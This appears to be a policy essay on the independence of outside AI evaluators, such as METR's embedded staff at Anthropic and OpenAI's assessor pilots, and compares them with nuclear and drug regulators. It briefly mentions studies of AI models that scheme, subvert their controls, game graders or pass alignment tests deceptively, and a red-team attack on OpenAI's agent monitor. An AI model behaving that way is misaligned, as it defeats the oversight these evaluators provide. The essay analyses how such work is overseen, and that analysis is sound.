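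METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, had also worked at OpenAI. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR.

The other groups differ in how they are funded and what they sell:

- Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Its early funders included Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. Apollo also offers a monitoring product called Watcher, so a developer it examines could become a customer.
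- Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that university researchers helped to found in 2024. It makes Docent, a tool for analysing how AI agents behave, and publishes its own policy on independence and transparency.
- Goodfire is a company backed by venture capital that studies the internal workings of models. Anthropic invested in its $50 million funding round in April 2025.
- Booz Allen is a defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients. It earns nearly all its revenue from the US government.

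Goodfire is in an unusual position because it now examines OpenAI while Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, owns some of Goodfire's shares. Anthropic's stake is probably too small to influence Goodfire's work, but OpenAI could easily use it to dismiss a harsh report.

Booz Allen depends on the government's approval, rather than a developer's, to survive. If the Pentagon had asked it to assess Claude during the dispute over Anthropic's contract, Booz Allen would have been judging a product its largest customer wanted to exclude. Its clients also commission the tests, so they would normally decide whether the public sees the results.

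Commercial testers may still look for things that research groups miss. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and don't measure how often models write insecure software or how much their answers vary. His firm has a commercial interest in testing, but a bank or hospital would reasonably want to know both.

### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The company announced the first arrangement on October 15. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices, and access to internal tools similar to what the company's own risk assessors have.

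METR chooses what to publish, and Anthropic says it can't veto the findings. Anthropic can require redactions, but only within categories of sensitive information set in advance, and it decides whether a passage belongs to one of them. Under the terms Anthropic has announced, METR couldn't appeal to an outside arbiter if it thought the company was stretching a category to hide an embarrassing fact.

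Anthropic compares METR's team to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because bank examiners work for the government, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave. Gyges is a hostile critic who accuses Amodei of bad faith without demonstrating it, but the point about authority is correct. METR itself once wrote, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

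Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fee, so it comes close to meeting the financial requirement. The operational requirement is harder to meet for a team that works at Anthropic's desks, on Anthropic's computers, with models only Anthropic can supply. Any embedded evaluator would have this difficulty.

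Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, though both have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. In December 2025, Accenture formed a business group with Anthropic to help companies adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 of its own staff to use it. A damaging report on Claude could therefore cost Accenture sales, even if Anthropic paid it nothing for the evaluation.

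Anthropic has promised to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. A law giving evaluators a right to stay would address Gyges's objection better than any promise Anthropic could make.

### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman responded to Amodei's pledge in September by promising that OpenAI would do the same. On November 16, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes pilots in which each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. Its protocols also cover disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

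Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the group sets out four questions about subversion, by which it means a model undermining its own alignment or the controls on it, or those of its successors:

- Does training reward models for subversion?
- Can tests bring it out?
- Does it happen when OpenAI's own staff use the models?
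- If a model reasoned about it, would anyone be able to tell?

Apollo knows OpenAI's methods well because the two have worked together before. They jointly tested OpenAI's training against scheming and showed that models can come to favour whatever scores well with the system grading them over what users ask for. That experience saves time, but Apollo will also be assessing methods it has helped to study and perhaps to improve. A newcomer might question assumptions the two teams now share. It is somewhat reassuring that the teams published unflattering results about OpenAI's models in their earlier research.

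Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter pilot, in which the group spends six weeks on site reviewing the tests OpenAI runs on its models in the later stages of training. Transluce wants to know how well those tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. This kind of review is useful because outsiders will never have time to repeat all of a developer's own tests.

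The pilots fall short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had described. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four groups good choices and is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily. But he notes that OpenAI left out Altman's stronger pledge when it presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

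| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff, as an ongoing arrangement | Separate pilots; Apollo has six people for four months, Transluce a team for six weeks |
| What they can see | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Material within a scope agreed for each group |
| Who controls publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Each group publishes its own findings; OpenAI can ask for a delay |
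| Redaction | Preset categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information |

Anthropic's terms are better for finding problems nobody thought to look for. Someone with an employee's access can investigate an odd setting immediately, whereas an assessor with a fixed scope would presumably need OpenAI's agreement to look outside that scope. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development than outsiders had usually tested models.

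OpenAI's plan has the advantage of using several groups, because if one goes easy on the company, another may not. This helps less when each group answers a different question. METR works with both developers, so it can compare them. Its website lists 25 technical staff, not counting its leaders, so the six at Anthropic would be about a quarter of them.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

An evaluator's published work offers some evidence of how independent it is. On October 20, METR reviewed a claim from Anthropic's published August risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low. METR read a fuller internal version of the report.

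In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This difference matters because the main reason for reassurance weakens every few months as more capable models are released.

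The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought. They could make that judgement only because they had read the internal report.

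This work came before the employee-like access, and the terms were worse. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or stopped its publication, but did neither. METR made small changes to wording and method after the company commented, but kept its conclusions.

### What Anthropic removed in November

METR's next reviews covered how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps to build its successors, more powerful models could arrive before anyone knows how to control them. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered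 a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning. Someone who had read only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

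For a companion assessment of the situation in October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of how training was going, and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask for access to the unreleased models, and did not get it. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from sure, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

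METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the assessment. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information, not just information in the preset categories it had announced three weeks earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show rival developers how to go faster.

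His argument is reasonable, since publishing a developer's most effective research methods could speed up the race that worries METR. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping them secret, and outsiders can't tell which reason led it to remove a given passage. A government reviewer or another trusted evaluator could have read the full version and checked whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions, without releasing it to competitors.

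METR had the right to report that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo won a similar right from OpenAI to explain the conditions and limits of its work. These rights make it harder for a company to pass off a restricted examination as a complete one, though they don't give readers the missing evidence.

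### Why one critical report is weak evidence

METR's October review shows that an evaluator can criticise a developer and keep its access, since METR continued to work at Anthropic afterwards. On October 22, METR also publicly reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, after a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system. OpenAI announced its agreement with METR less than a month later.

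But the stakes in the October review were fairly low for Anthropic. METR criticised the company's reasoning but agreed with its conclusion, so the review didn't threaten a model's release. A much better test of independence would be a finding, just before a launch worth billions of dollars, that a finished model was too dangerous to use. No published report from these arrangements has yet contained such a finding.

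The public also sees only the examinations that companies allow. A developer with something to hide could refuse to take part, narrow the scope to exclude the problem, or choose a more accommodating evaluator. METR's experience suggests that this worry is realistic. Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and then approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the exercise's design, which let a developer drop out without the public being told.

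That option probably persuaded cautious companies to join, and the public learned more from a flawed exercise than it would have from none. But because of that option, a list of published reports can't show how often an evaluator found something a company wouldn't accept. A register of every examination started, including those a developer cancelled, would make the record much more useful.

METR may also be unrepresentative of outside evaluators. It has a large reserve of donations and an established reputation, and a developer that cut off its access would attract bad publicity. A small new group that needed access to one company's models to survive would risk more by publishing a harsh report.

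There is also no agreed way yet to tell a good assessment from a bad one. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, describes the science of loss-of-control risk as "nascent" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Companies don't make standard claims about this risk that an evaluator could confirm or refute, and a model may score well on an alignment test only because it learned in training to pass such tests. Two honest evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence. If their reports are also mostly redacted, readers can't tell whether they disagree because of judgement or bias.

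### The marriage, the shared office and effective altruism

In September, Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the leading developers. Critics had singled out people at METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

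METR told Curi that it doesn't take funding from frontier developers, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The investigator therefore wasn't examining a company while married to a member of its foundation's board. There could still be an appearance of conflict, because board appointments usually follow weeks or months of discussion, and METR didn't tell Curi when the discussions with Christiano began. Nothing in Curi's account suggests that the marriage changed the findings.

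Gyges makes a broader complaint about personal ties, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also disclosed that it worked from Constellation, a research centre that hosted some developers' staff. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw from examining Anthropic. The comparison is useful, but financial auditing has hundreds of thousands of qualified people, and a firm can easily replace an auditor who has a conflict.

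METR has about two dozen technical staff, and some of them presumably have no close connection to OpenAI. METR's defenders can argue that the field is too small to avoid such ties, since people who understand frontier models studied together, worked for the same few employers and sometimes married each other. That may be true of the field as a whole, but it doesn't show that a particular person had to lead a particular investigation. For the most specialised work, METR may have far fewer people to choose from, and a second reviewer without such ties could then check the findings.

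A separate objection concerns evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much AI safety work. Many people in the movement believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics who find that view exaggerated fear that evaluators from the movement are committed to a conclusion in advance and will look for danger until they find it. A government that wants to promote AI has its own reasons to raise this objection.

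Gyges suspects the opposite bias, towards Anthropic. Coefficient Giving is the movement's largest funder of AI work, and its main donors are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its financial tie to Coefficient, but says that $10 million of METR's recent money came from a programme that Coefficient had funded at the research organisation RAND. Gyges guesses that the money was always meant for METR, but admits there is no proof.

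The October review doesn't clearly support either suspicion. An evaluator determined to raise the alarm would probably not have agreed that the risk was low, and one determined to protect Anthropic would probably have criticized its methods less. Shared beliefs could still influence which dangers METR chooses to study. It concentrates on the risk of losing control of AI, so someone more worried about discrimination or surveillance would need other evaluators. Having groups with different views and funders examine the same model would address this better than looking for evaluators with no opinions.

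### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. Mathematicians wrote the problems for pay. OpenAI had commissioned the work, but its agreement with Epoch prevented Epoch from saying so. OpenAI's role as funder became public only later.

Epoch first disclosed OpenAI's support on December 20, 2024, in a revised version of its paper. The same day, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. In January 2025, a contractor's online complaint drew wider attention to the arrangement. Some of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was paying, or that it would have access to most of the problems and their solutions.

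Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, acknowledged that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems that OpenAI couldn't see. Epoch's lead mathematician thought OpenAI's score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

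When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and found a score of about 10 percent, well below what OpenAI had reported in December. The gap isn't evidence of cheating, because OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different version of the model. Epoch also published its result even though it was unlikely to please OpenAI, its funder. The harm came from keeping OpenAI's role secret. Mathematicians lost the chance to refuse the work, and readers in December had to interpret a striking result without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and seen most of the answers.

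## How does nuclear safety keep inspectors apart from operators?

The owner of an American nuclear plant cannot make the government inspectors who work on its site every day leave, whereas Anthropic can ask METR's evaluators to leave its offices. The inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors and can order an unsafe one to shut down. Nuclear regulators have long faced the same shortage of neutral experts as AI vetting bodies, because many people who understand reactors learned about them from the companies that run them or the government offices that promote them.

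### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both help companies build nuclear plants and decide whether those plants were safe. An official who delayed a licence was slowing a programme that the agency was supposed to advance. In 1974, Congress split these jobs between two new agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975, took over licensing and inspection, and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

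Five commissioners run the NRC. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for staggered five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party, as Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission* (2026) explains. Under the original design, the president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct.

Licence holders pay for most of the NRC's budget through annual fees and hourly charges for particular reviews. But Congress decides how much the agency may spend, and the agency sets the fees. A plant owner can't choose its inspector or withhold payment because of a bad report. In this respect the NRC is better protected than the private evaluators in several AI proposals, whom developers would hire directly.

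*Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of how the nuclear industry lost its early political protection, found evidence that the split made American plants safer. But the improvement wasn't immediate. Four years after the NRC opened, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, many of whose staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission.

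### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of METI, the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

NAIIC's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO. Japan's parliament had set up the commission, which interviewed 1,167 people. NISA, one of the regulators, and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all its power. NISA kept no record of its instructions to TEPCO about this risk and did not tell the public about it. It told operators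 that they did not need to plan for a long loss of power, then asked them to write the justification for that decision. It also accepted a method for estimating tsunami heights without checking it, even though power companies had been improperly involved in choosing it.

NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator at the time of the Fukushima accident, was part of METI, the ministry that promoted nuclear power. NAIIC, the parliamentary commission that investigated the accident, attributed NISA's capture by the industry both to this conflict of interest and to a lack of expertise. Officials who can't do a calculation themselves have to trust the company's, and moving NISA to another ministry would not have fixed that. An AI vetting body with no ties to developers could fail in the same way if its staff couldn't design their own tests.

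The government then had to staff a new regulator, and most of the available people worked for METI. Sekine's *METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency* reported in February 2012 that 354 METI employees on loan to NISA would make up more than 70 percent of the new agency's staff. If they could return to the ministry, their promotions might depend on pleasing its managers. A "no-return rule" would have prevented this, but the government planned to apply it to only seven senior posts, apparently because it feared that officials would otherwise refuse to join. The agency expected to hire just 12 people of its own in its first year.

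In June 2012, shortly before the inquiry reported, parliament passed a law stricter than that plan. It bars staff of the new Nuclear Regulation Authority from transferring to any government body that promotes nuclear energy, although it allowed exceptions in unavoidable cases for the first five years. It also bars employees of nuclear operators from serving as commissioners (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012). Commissioners serve five-year terms. Apart from a few automatic disqualifications, the prime minister can dismiss them only for incapacity or misconduct, and only with the consent of both houses of parliament.

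The transfer rule bars officials from moving to METI but does not stop METI officials from joining the authority. RNA News' *Credible nuclear regulation needs independence, transparency* reported that former METI officials held the top three posts in the authority's secretariat while it was dealing with a proposal to let old reactors run longer.

The authority also borrows staff from the companies it regulates, including some who work in its licensing departments. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a statement by an anti-nuclear campaign group, objects to this practice. CNIC accepts that the borrowed staff are a small share of the authority's 1,064 employees and may not work on matters involving their own company. But their number has risen significantly since 2012. Japan reorganised its regulator faster than it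 could train new experts, so it again took some of them from the industry.

### Pressure on the NRC in 2025 and 2026

The American split held for about 50 years. In February 2025, President Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review. NRC commissioners had voted on draft rules in public and published their reasons. Michigan Public (2025) reported that they would now vote in a closed session, after which the White House would have up to 90 days to review the rule. According to the NRC, the president decides if the commission and the White House disagree (Camacho, 2026, *How the NRC lost its independence*).

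In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, before his term ended. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) quotes a White House spokeswoman as saying organisations work better when leaders are "rowing in the same direction". Hanson said Trump had fired him without cause. Another Democrat, Bradley Crowell, later told lawmakers that he too could lose his job "on any given day", according to E&E News' *Dem NRC members warn they could be fired over safety decisions*.

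The Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, has also gained influence over the regulator. Camacho reports that department officials sit on a committee steering the NRC's reforms, and that the NRC lost more than 10 percent of its staff in a year. Three current officials, speaking anonymously, said the NRC made major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House. David Wright, then the NRC's chair, told senators that an Energy Department lawyer at a meeting had expected the NRC to "sort of rubber-stamp" reactor designs approved elsewhere in government, and that he had objected. Another person familiar with the meeting said the lawyer had only proposed that the agencies do their reviews at the same time.

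The limit on party membership did little to prevent any of this. The commission went from three Democrats and two Republicans when Trump took office to three Republicans and two Democrats by January 2026, and the limit allows both.

The administration argues that the NRC held back nuclear power for decades. Ho Nieh, who became chair in January 2026, defended the agency's autonomy that June but said that soaring demand for electricity required faster licensing, according to *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026). A safety agency can be too slow, but the White House review has also caused delays. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion energy in May 2025, and the White House was still reviewing it in February 2026.

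*Trump v. Slaughter* then removed the commissioners' legal protection from dismissal, so Japan's regulator now has stronger legal protection than the American one. In The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), Rowell and Mathews argue that a nuclear accident is now more likely unless the NRC itself, the nuclear industry, insurers and Congress do more to prevent one. Their claim is a forecast, and other safeguards remain, including the NRC's legal duty to protect the public. But the NRC is also rewriting many of its rules at once. A September 18 letter on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website (2026) counts 47 affected regulations and asks whether the agency has assessed the combined effect on safety.

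### Inspectors who work at the plant

The NRC first posted inspectors permanently at nuclear plants in 1978. By 1981 it had them at every operating site, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. Each plant now has at least two. They visit the control room, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees whether they have safety concerns. They sometimes inspect at night and on weekends. The NRC recruits some of them from the nuclear industry or the navy and others straight from college, then trains them and makes them pass an examination. Because it can train graduates, it doesn't have to hire all its experts from the companies it inspects.

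An inspector who spends years at one plant may come to see problems the way its employees do. The NRC has several rules to prevent this:

- Inspectors must tell their managers about any existing relationships with plant staff, and the NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees.
- Inspectors, their spouses and their young children may not own shares or bonds in companies on a list the NRC keeps, which covers the owners of nuclear plants.
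- Inspectors spend at least one week a year inspecting another site.
- Managers watch inspectors at work and assess their objectivity every year.

The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, the manual chapter containing the last two rules, defines objectivity as being neither partial to the company nor antagonistic towards it. It also tells senior managers to ask plant owners for feedback on the NRC's work. Their feedback could expose an inspector who bullies plant staff, but it also lets a company complain about one who is merely thorough. Managers have to check whether a complaint is valid before acting on it.

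The 2005 version of the chapter (NRC, 2005) limited a resident inspector's posting to seven years, and the agency still described that limit in 2022. The March 2025 version doesn't mention it, although the limit may survive elsewhere in the agency's rules. A drawback of rotation is that each new inspector has to learn the plant from scratch. A staff paper (NRC, 1997) found that resident inspectors were less experienced than in the past and that more of them were leaving each year. An AI vetting body that moved its few specialists too often would have the same difficulty.

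### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

These rules did not prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, its owner, FirstEnergy, discovered that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The lid was six inches thick, but at that spot only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained, and it had begun to bulge. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

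GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, says the resident inspectors knew about acid deposits on the lid and clogged air monitors. They didn't recognise these as warning signs, so they didn't fully report them to colleagues who might have recognised them. The NRC also inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it considered FirstEnergy a "good performer".

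The NRC then missed a chance to find the damage sooner. After another plant discovered cracked tubes, the agency asked Davis-Besse and similar plants to check theirs by the end of 2001 or explain why they were safe without doing so. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a planned shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency accepted a mid-February shutdown instead. GAO found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even its low estimate was above the level it normally accepts.

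According to the trade magazine ENR, the NRC's own inspector general concluded that the delay was due in large part to concern for FirstEnergy's finances. The commissioners unanimously rejected most of the inspector general's findings. Meserve (2003) called them "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" in the commissioners' reply, *Report on NRC’s Regulation of Davis-Besse*. If the inspector general was right, officials gave too much weight to the company's costs even though they had no financial stake in it, so a ban on owning shares wouldn't have stopped them.

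In 2005 the NRC revised its manual to emphasise that inspectors should not track trends in minor findings, and the 2025 version still forbids it. This is presumably meant to keep inspectors focused on serious matters, but the acid deposits at Davis-Besse had also looked minor. Evaluators inside an AI developer, like those from METR at Anthropic, will also come across many small oddities. They need specialists outside the company who can help them tell which ones matter.

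### International inspectors and the right to refuse them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material from power plants and laboratories to weapons. It employs its inspectors directly, as international civil servants, and its statute forbids them from taking instructions from any government, including their own.

The United Nations learned in Iraq why it matters to employ inspectors directly. In the 1990s, governments lent and paid many of its weapons inspectors there. Reports in 1999 that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq badly damaged trust in them. When the UN set up a successor body, it employed the staff itself.

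A state that accepts IAEA inspections can still refuse a particular inspector. Under the standard agreement, the agency proposes a person by name and the state has 30 days to reply. The state can refuse without giving a reason or withdraw its consent later, and in either case the agency must propose somebody else. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the agency's director general can take the matter to its board of governors.

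States want the right to reject inspectors partly because they fear spies, but they can also use it to remove inspectors who know too much about their nuclear programs. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors who, according to the IAEA, made up about a third of the agency's most experienced team for the country. The agency protested but could not send them back.

AI developers might ask for a similar right to refuse evaluators, and they would sometimes have good reason, for example if an evaluator was about to join a competitor. The IAEA's experience suggests that a developer should have to explain each objection to someone who can overrule it. There are so few AI evaluators that a company could otherwise weaken an inspection considerably by refusing two or three of them.

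### How nuclear operators review one another

Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). All of them belong to it. INPO has permanent employees but also borrows engineers and managers from its members, usually for a year or two. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies visits each plant, watches people at work and compares what it sees with INPO's standards.

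INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the grade or the report, although NRC staff can read the report at the plant. At a private annual meeting, chief executives hear how their plants compare with others. The mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants also considers the grade when setting premiums.

In *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews, Rees calls INPO a surprising success for self-regulation and describes safety practice before Three Mile Island as appalling. Executives changed their attitude because they believed another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Even the best-run company therefore had a reason to care about safety at the worst-run one, and its chief executive could put pressure on a colleague who was letting the others down.

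Rees concludes that INPO owes much of its authority to its members' fear of the NRC. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO's president then sent a scathing letter to the owner's board of directors, and the company's top executives soon left.

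How much INPO improved safety is unclear. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s, but the NRC was also demanding more of plants then. INPO's teams visited Davis-Besse during the years when the reactor lid was probably corroding. Since the grades are secret, outsiders can't check whether INPO is too lenient.

Japan shows how cooperation between operators can go wrong. According to NAIIC, power companies delayed and weakened rules on severe accidents by lobbying NISA through their joint federation. Their shared interest was much the same as that of the American companies, but they had little to fear from NISA.

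### Which of INPO's conditions hold among AI developers

AI developers do meet one condition, because the group is small. A handful of companies build most frontier models, and their chief executives know one another. But peer pressure has little effect on companies outside the group. INPO includes every American operator, whereas Meta and many open-source developers may stay out of the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. Chinese developers are even less likely to join.

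An accident at one AI developer only partly hurts the others. Trouble can spread, as when OpenAI limited the release of its next model after the government froze Anthropic's models in June 2026. But a developer can also win customers while a rival's model is off the market. The electricity companies that founded INPO mostly had regional monopolies and couldn't take one another's customers. US law also makes nuclear plant owners share the cost of accidents directly, an arrangement AI developers don't have. If damage from an accident exceeds the insurance on one plant, the owners of all the others must contribute, with a maximum of more than $100 million per reactor.

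Competition also makes it harder to lend staff. An engineer from one electricity company could spend two weeks at another's plant without learning anything that would hurt the host's business, but an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks at Anthropic might learn how to train a better model. Still, INPO survived when many electricity markets opened to competition in the 1990s, so competition may be a bigger obstacle to starting such a body than to keeping one going.

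The largest gap is that the United States has no AI regulator like the NRC. The Standards Authority would have no legal force, so a developer that got a bad grade could carry on as before. The government showed that it can act when it froze Anthropic's models, but it did so without an established procedure, so developers can't tell what would protect them next time. The FRONTIER Act would make the threat of government action more predictable. The EU's AI Office can already restrict a model, though it has barely begun to use that power.

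Insurance could supply some of the missing pressure. The Regulatory Review notes that the law requires nuclear operators to carry private insurance, and Rowell and Mathews expect insurers to raise premiums for companies that can't show they manage risk carefully. American law doesn't require AI developers to insure against catastrophic harm. If it did, insurers would want a way to tell careful developers from careless ones, and a peer-review body's grade could affect each company's premium.

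INPO's reviewers could also agree on what a well-run plant looked like, because they had worked in similar ones. AI evaluators don't yet agree in this way on what makes a model safe. Developers' employees could start by reviewing routine practices at each other's companies, such as whether monitoring covers every AI agent and whether staff report incidents promptly. These practices are easier to judge than a model's alignment, and a visitor can check them without seeing how a rival trains its models.

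## How does medicine handle reviewers with ties to industry?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may go on sale in the United States, gets most of its money for reviewing drugs from the drug industry. Every five years, the FDA and the industry negotiate an agreement on how the agency will use that money. American nuclear plants also pay fees to their regulator, but they don't negotiate with it over how it will use them.

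Medicine also relies on people outside government who have ties to industry. The FDA takes advice from scientists who may have worked for drug companies, and in the European Union, manufacturers choose and pay the private firms that certify their medical devices.

### How drug companies pay for drug reviews

In the late 1980s, the FDA took 29 months on average to review a drug application, according to the *FDA User Fee Issue Brief* (2023) from ASPE, the US health department's policy office. The delays cost manufacturers sales and kept new treatments from patients, including people with AIDS. The agency was slow mainly because it lacked money, so in 1992 Congress allowed it to charge manufacturers fees.

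A company pays the FDA one fee when it applies for approval of a drug and another every year for each drug it has on the market. It owes the application fee even if the FDA rejects the drug. Approving more drugs doesn't raise the agency's total fee revenue, because a formula in the law determines the target and the agency sets individual fees to reach it. All the fees go into one pool, so a reviewer's salary doesn't depend on the company whose drug is under review.

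In fiscal year 2025, the FDA spent $1.36 billion in fees and $399 million in taxpayers' money on reviewing drugs, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Fees covered 77 percent of the cost, up from 7 percent in 1993. This money supported the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff. The law requires Congress to keep contributing a minimum amount, based on what the FDA spent in 1997. Adjusted for inflation, that minimum was $288 million in 2025, or about 16 percent of the total.

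Pooling the fees protects individual decisions fairly well, but the industry has much more influence when it renegotiates the whole arrangement with the FDA. FDA officials and company representatives meet in private and agree on performance goals, chiefly how quickly the agency will decide on applications. Congress has generally accepted the terms unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). The agency has a strong reason to reach a deal because its authority to collect fees expires every five years. The current law runs until September 30, 2027, and the FDA published a proposed agreement for the following five years in August 2026, according to *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, a summary by the law firm Akin.

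Patients and consumers have their own meetings with the FDA during the negotiations. *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026) studied the minutes of 22 such meetings and concluded that they mostly served as listening sessions. Even at these meetings, 45 of the 54 attendees in the latest round studied had financial, leadership or working ties to the drug industry.

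### Whether the fees made reviews faster or less safe

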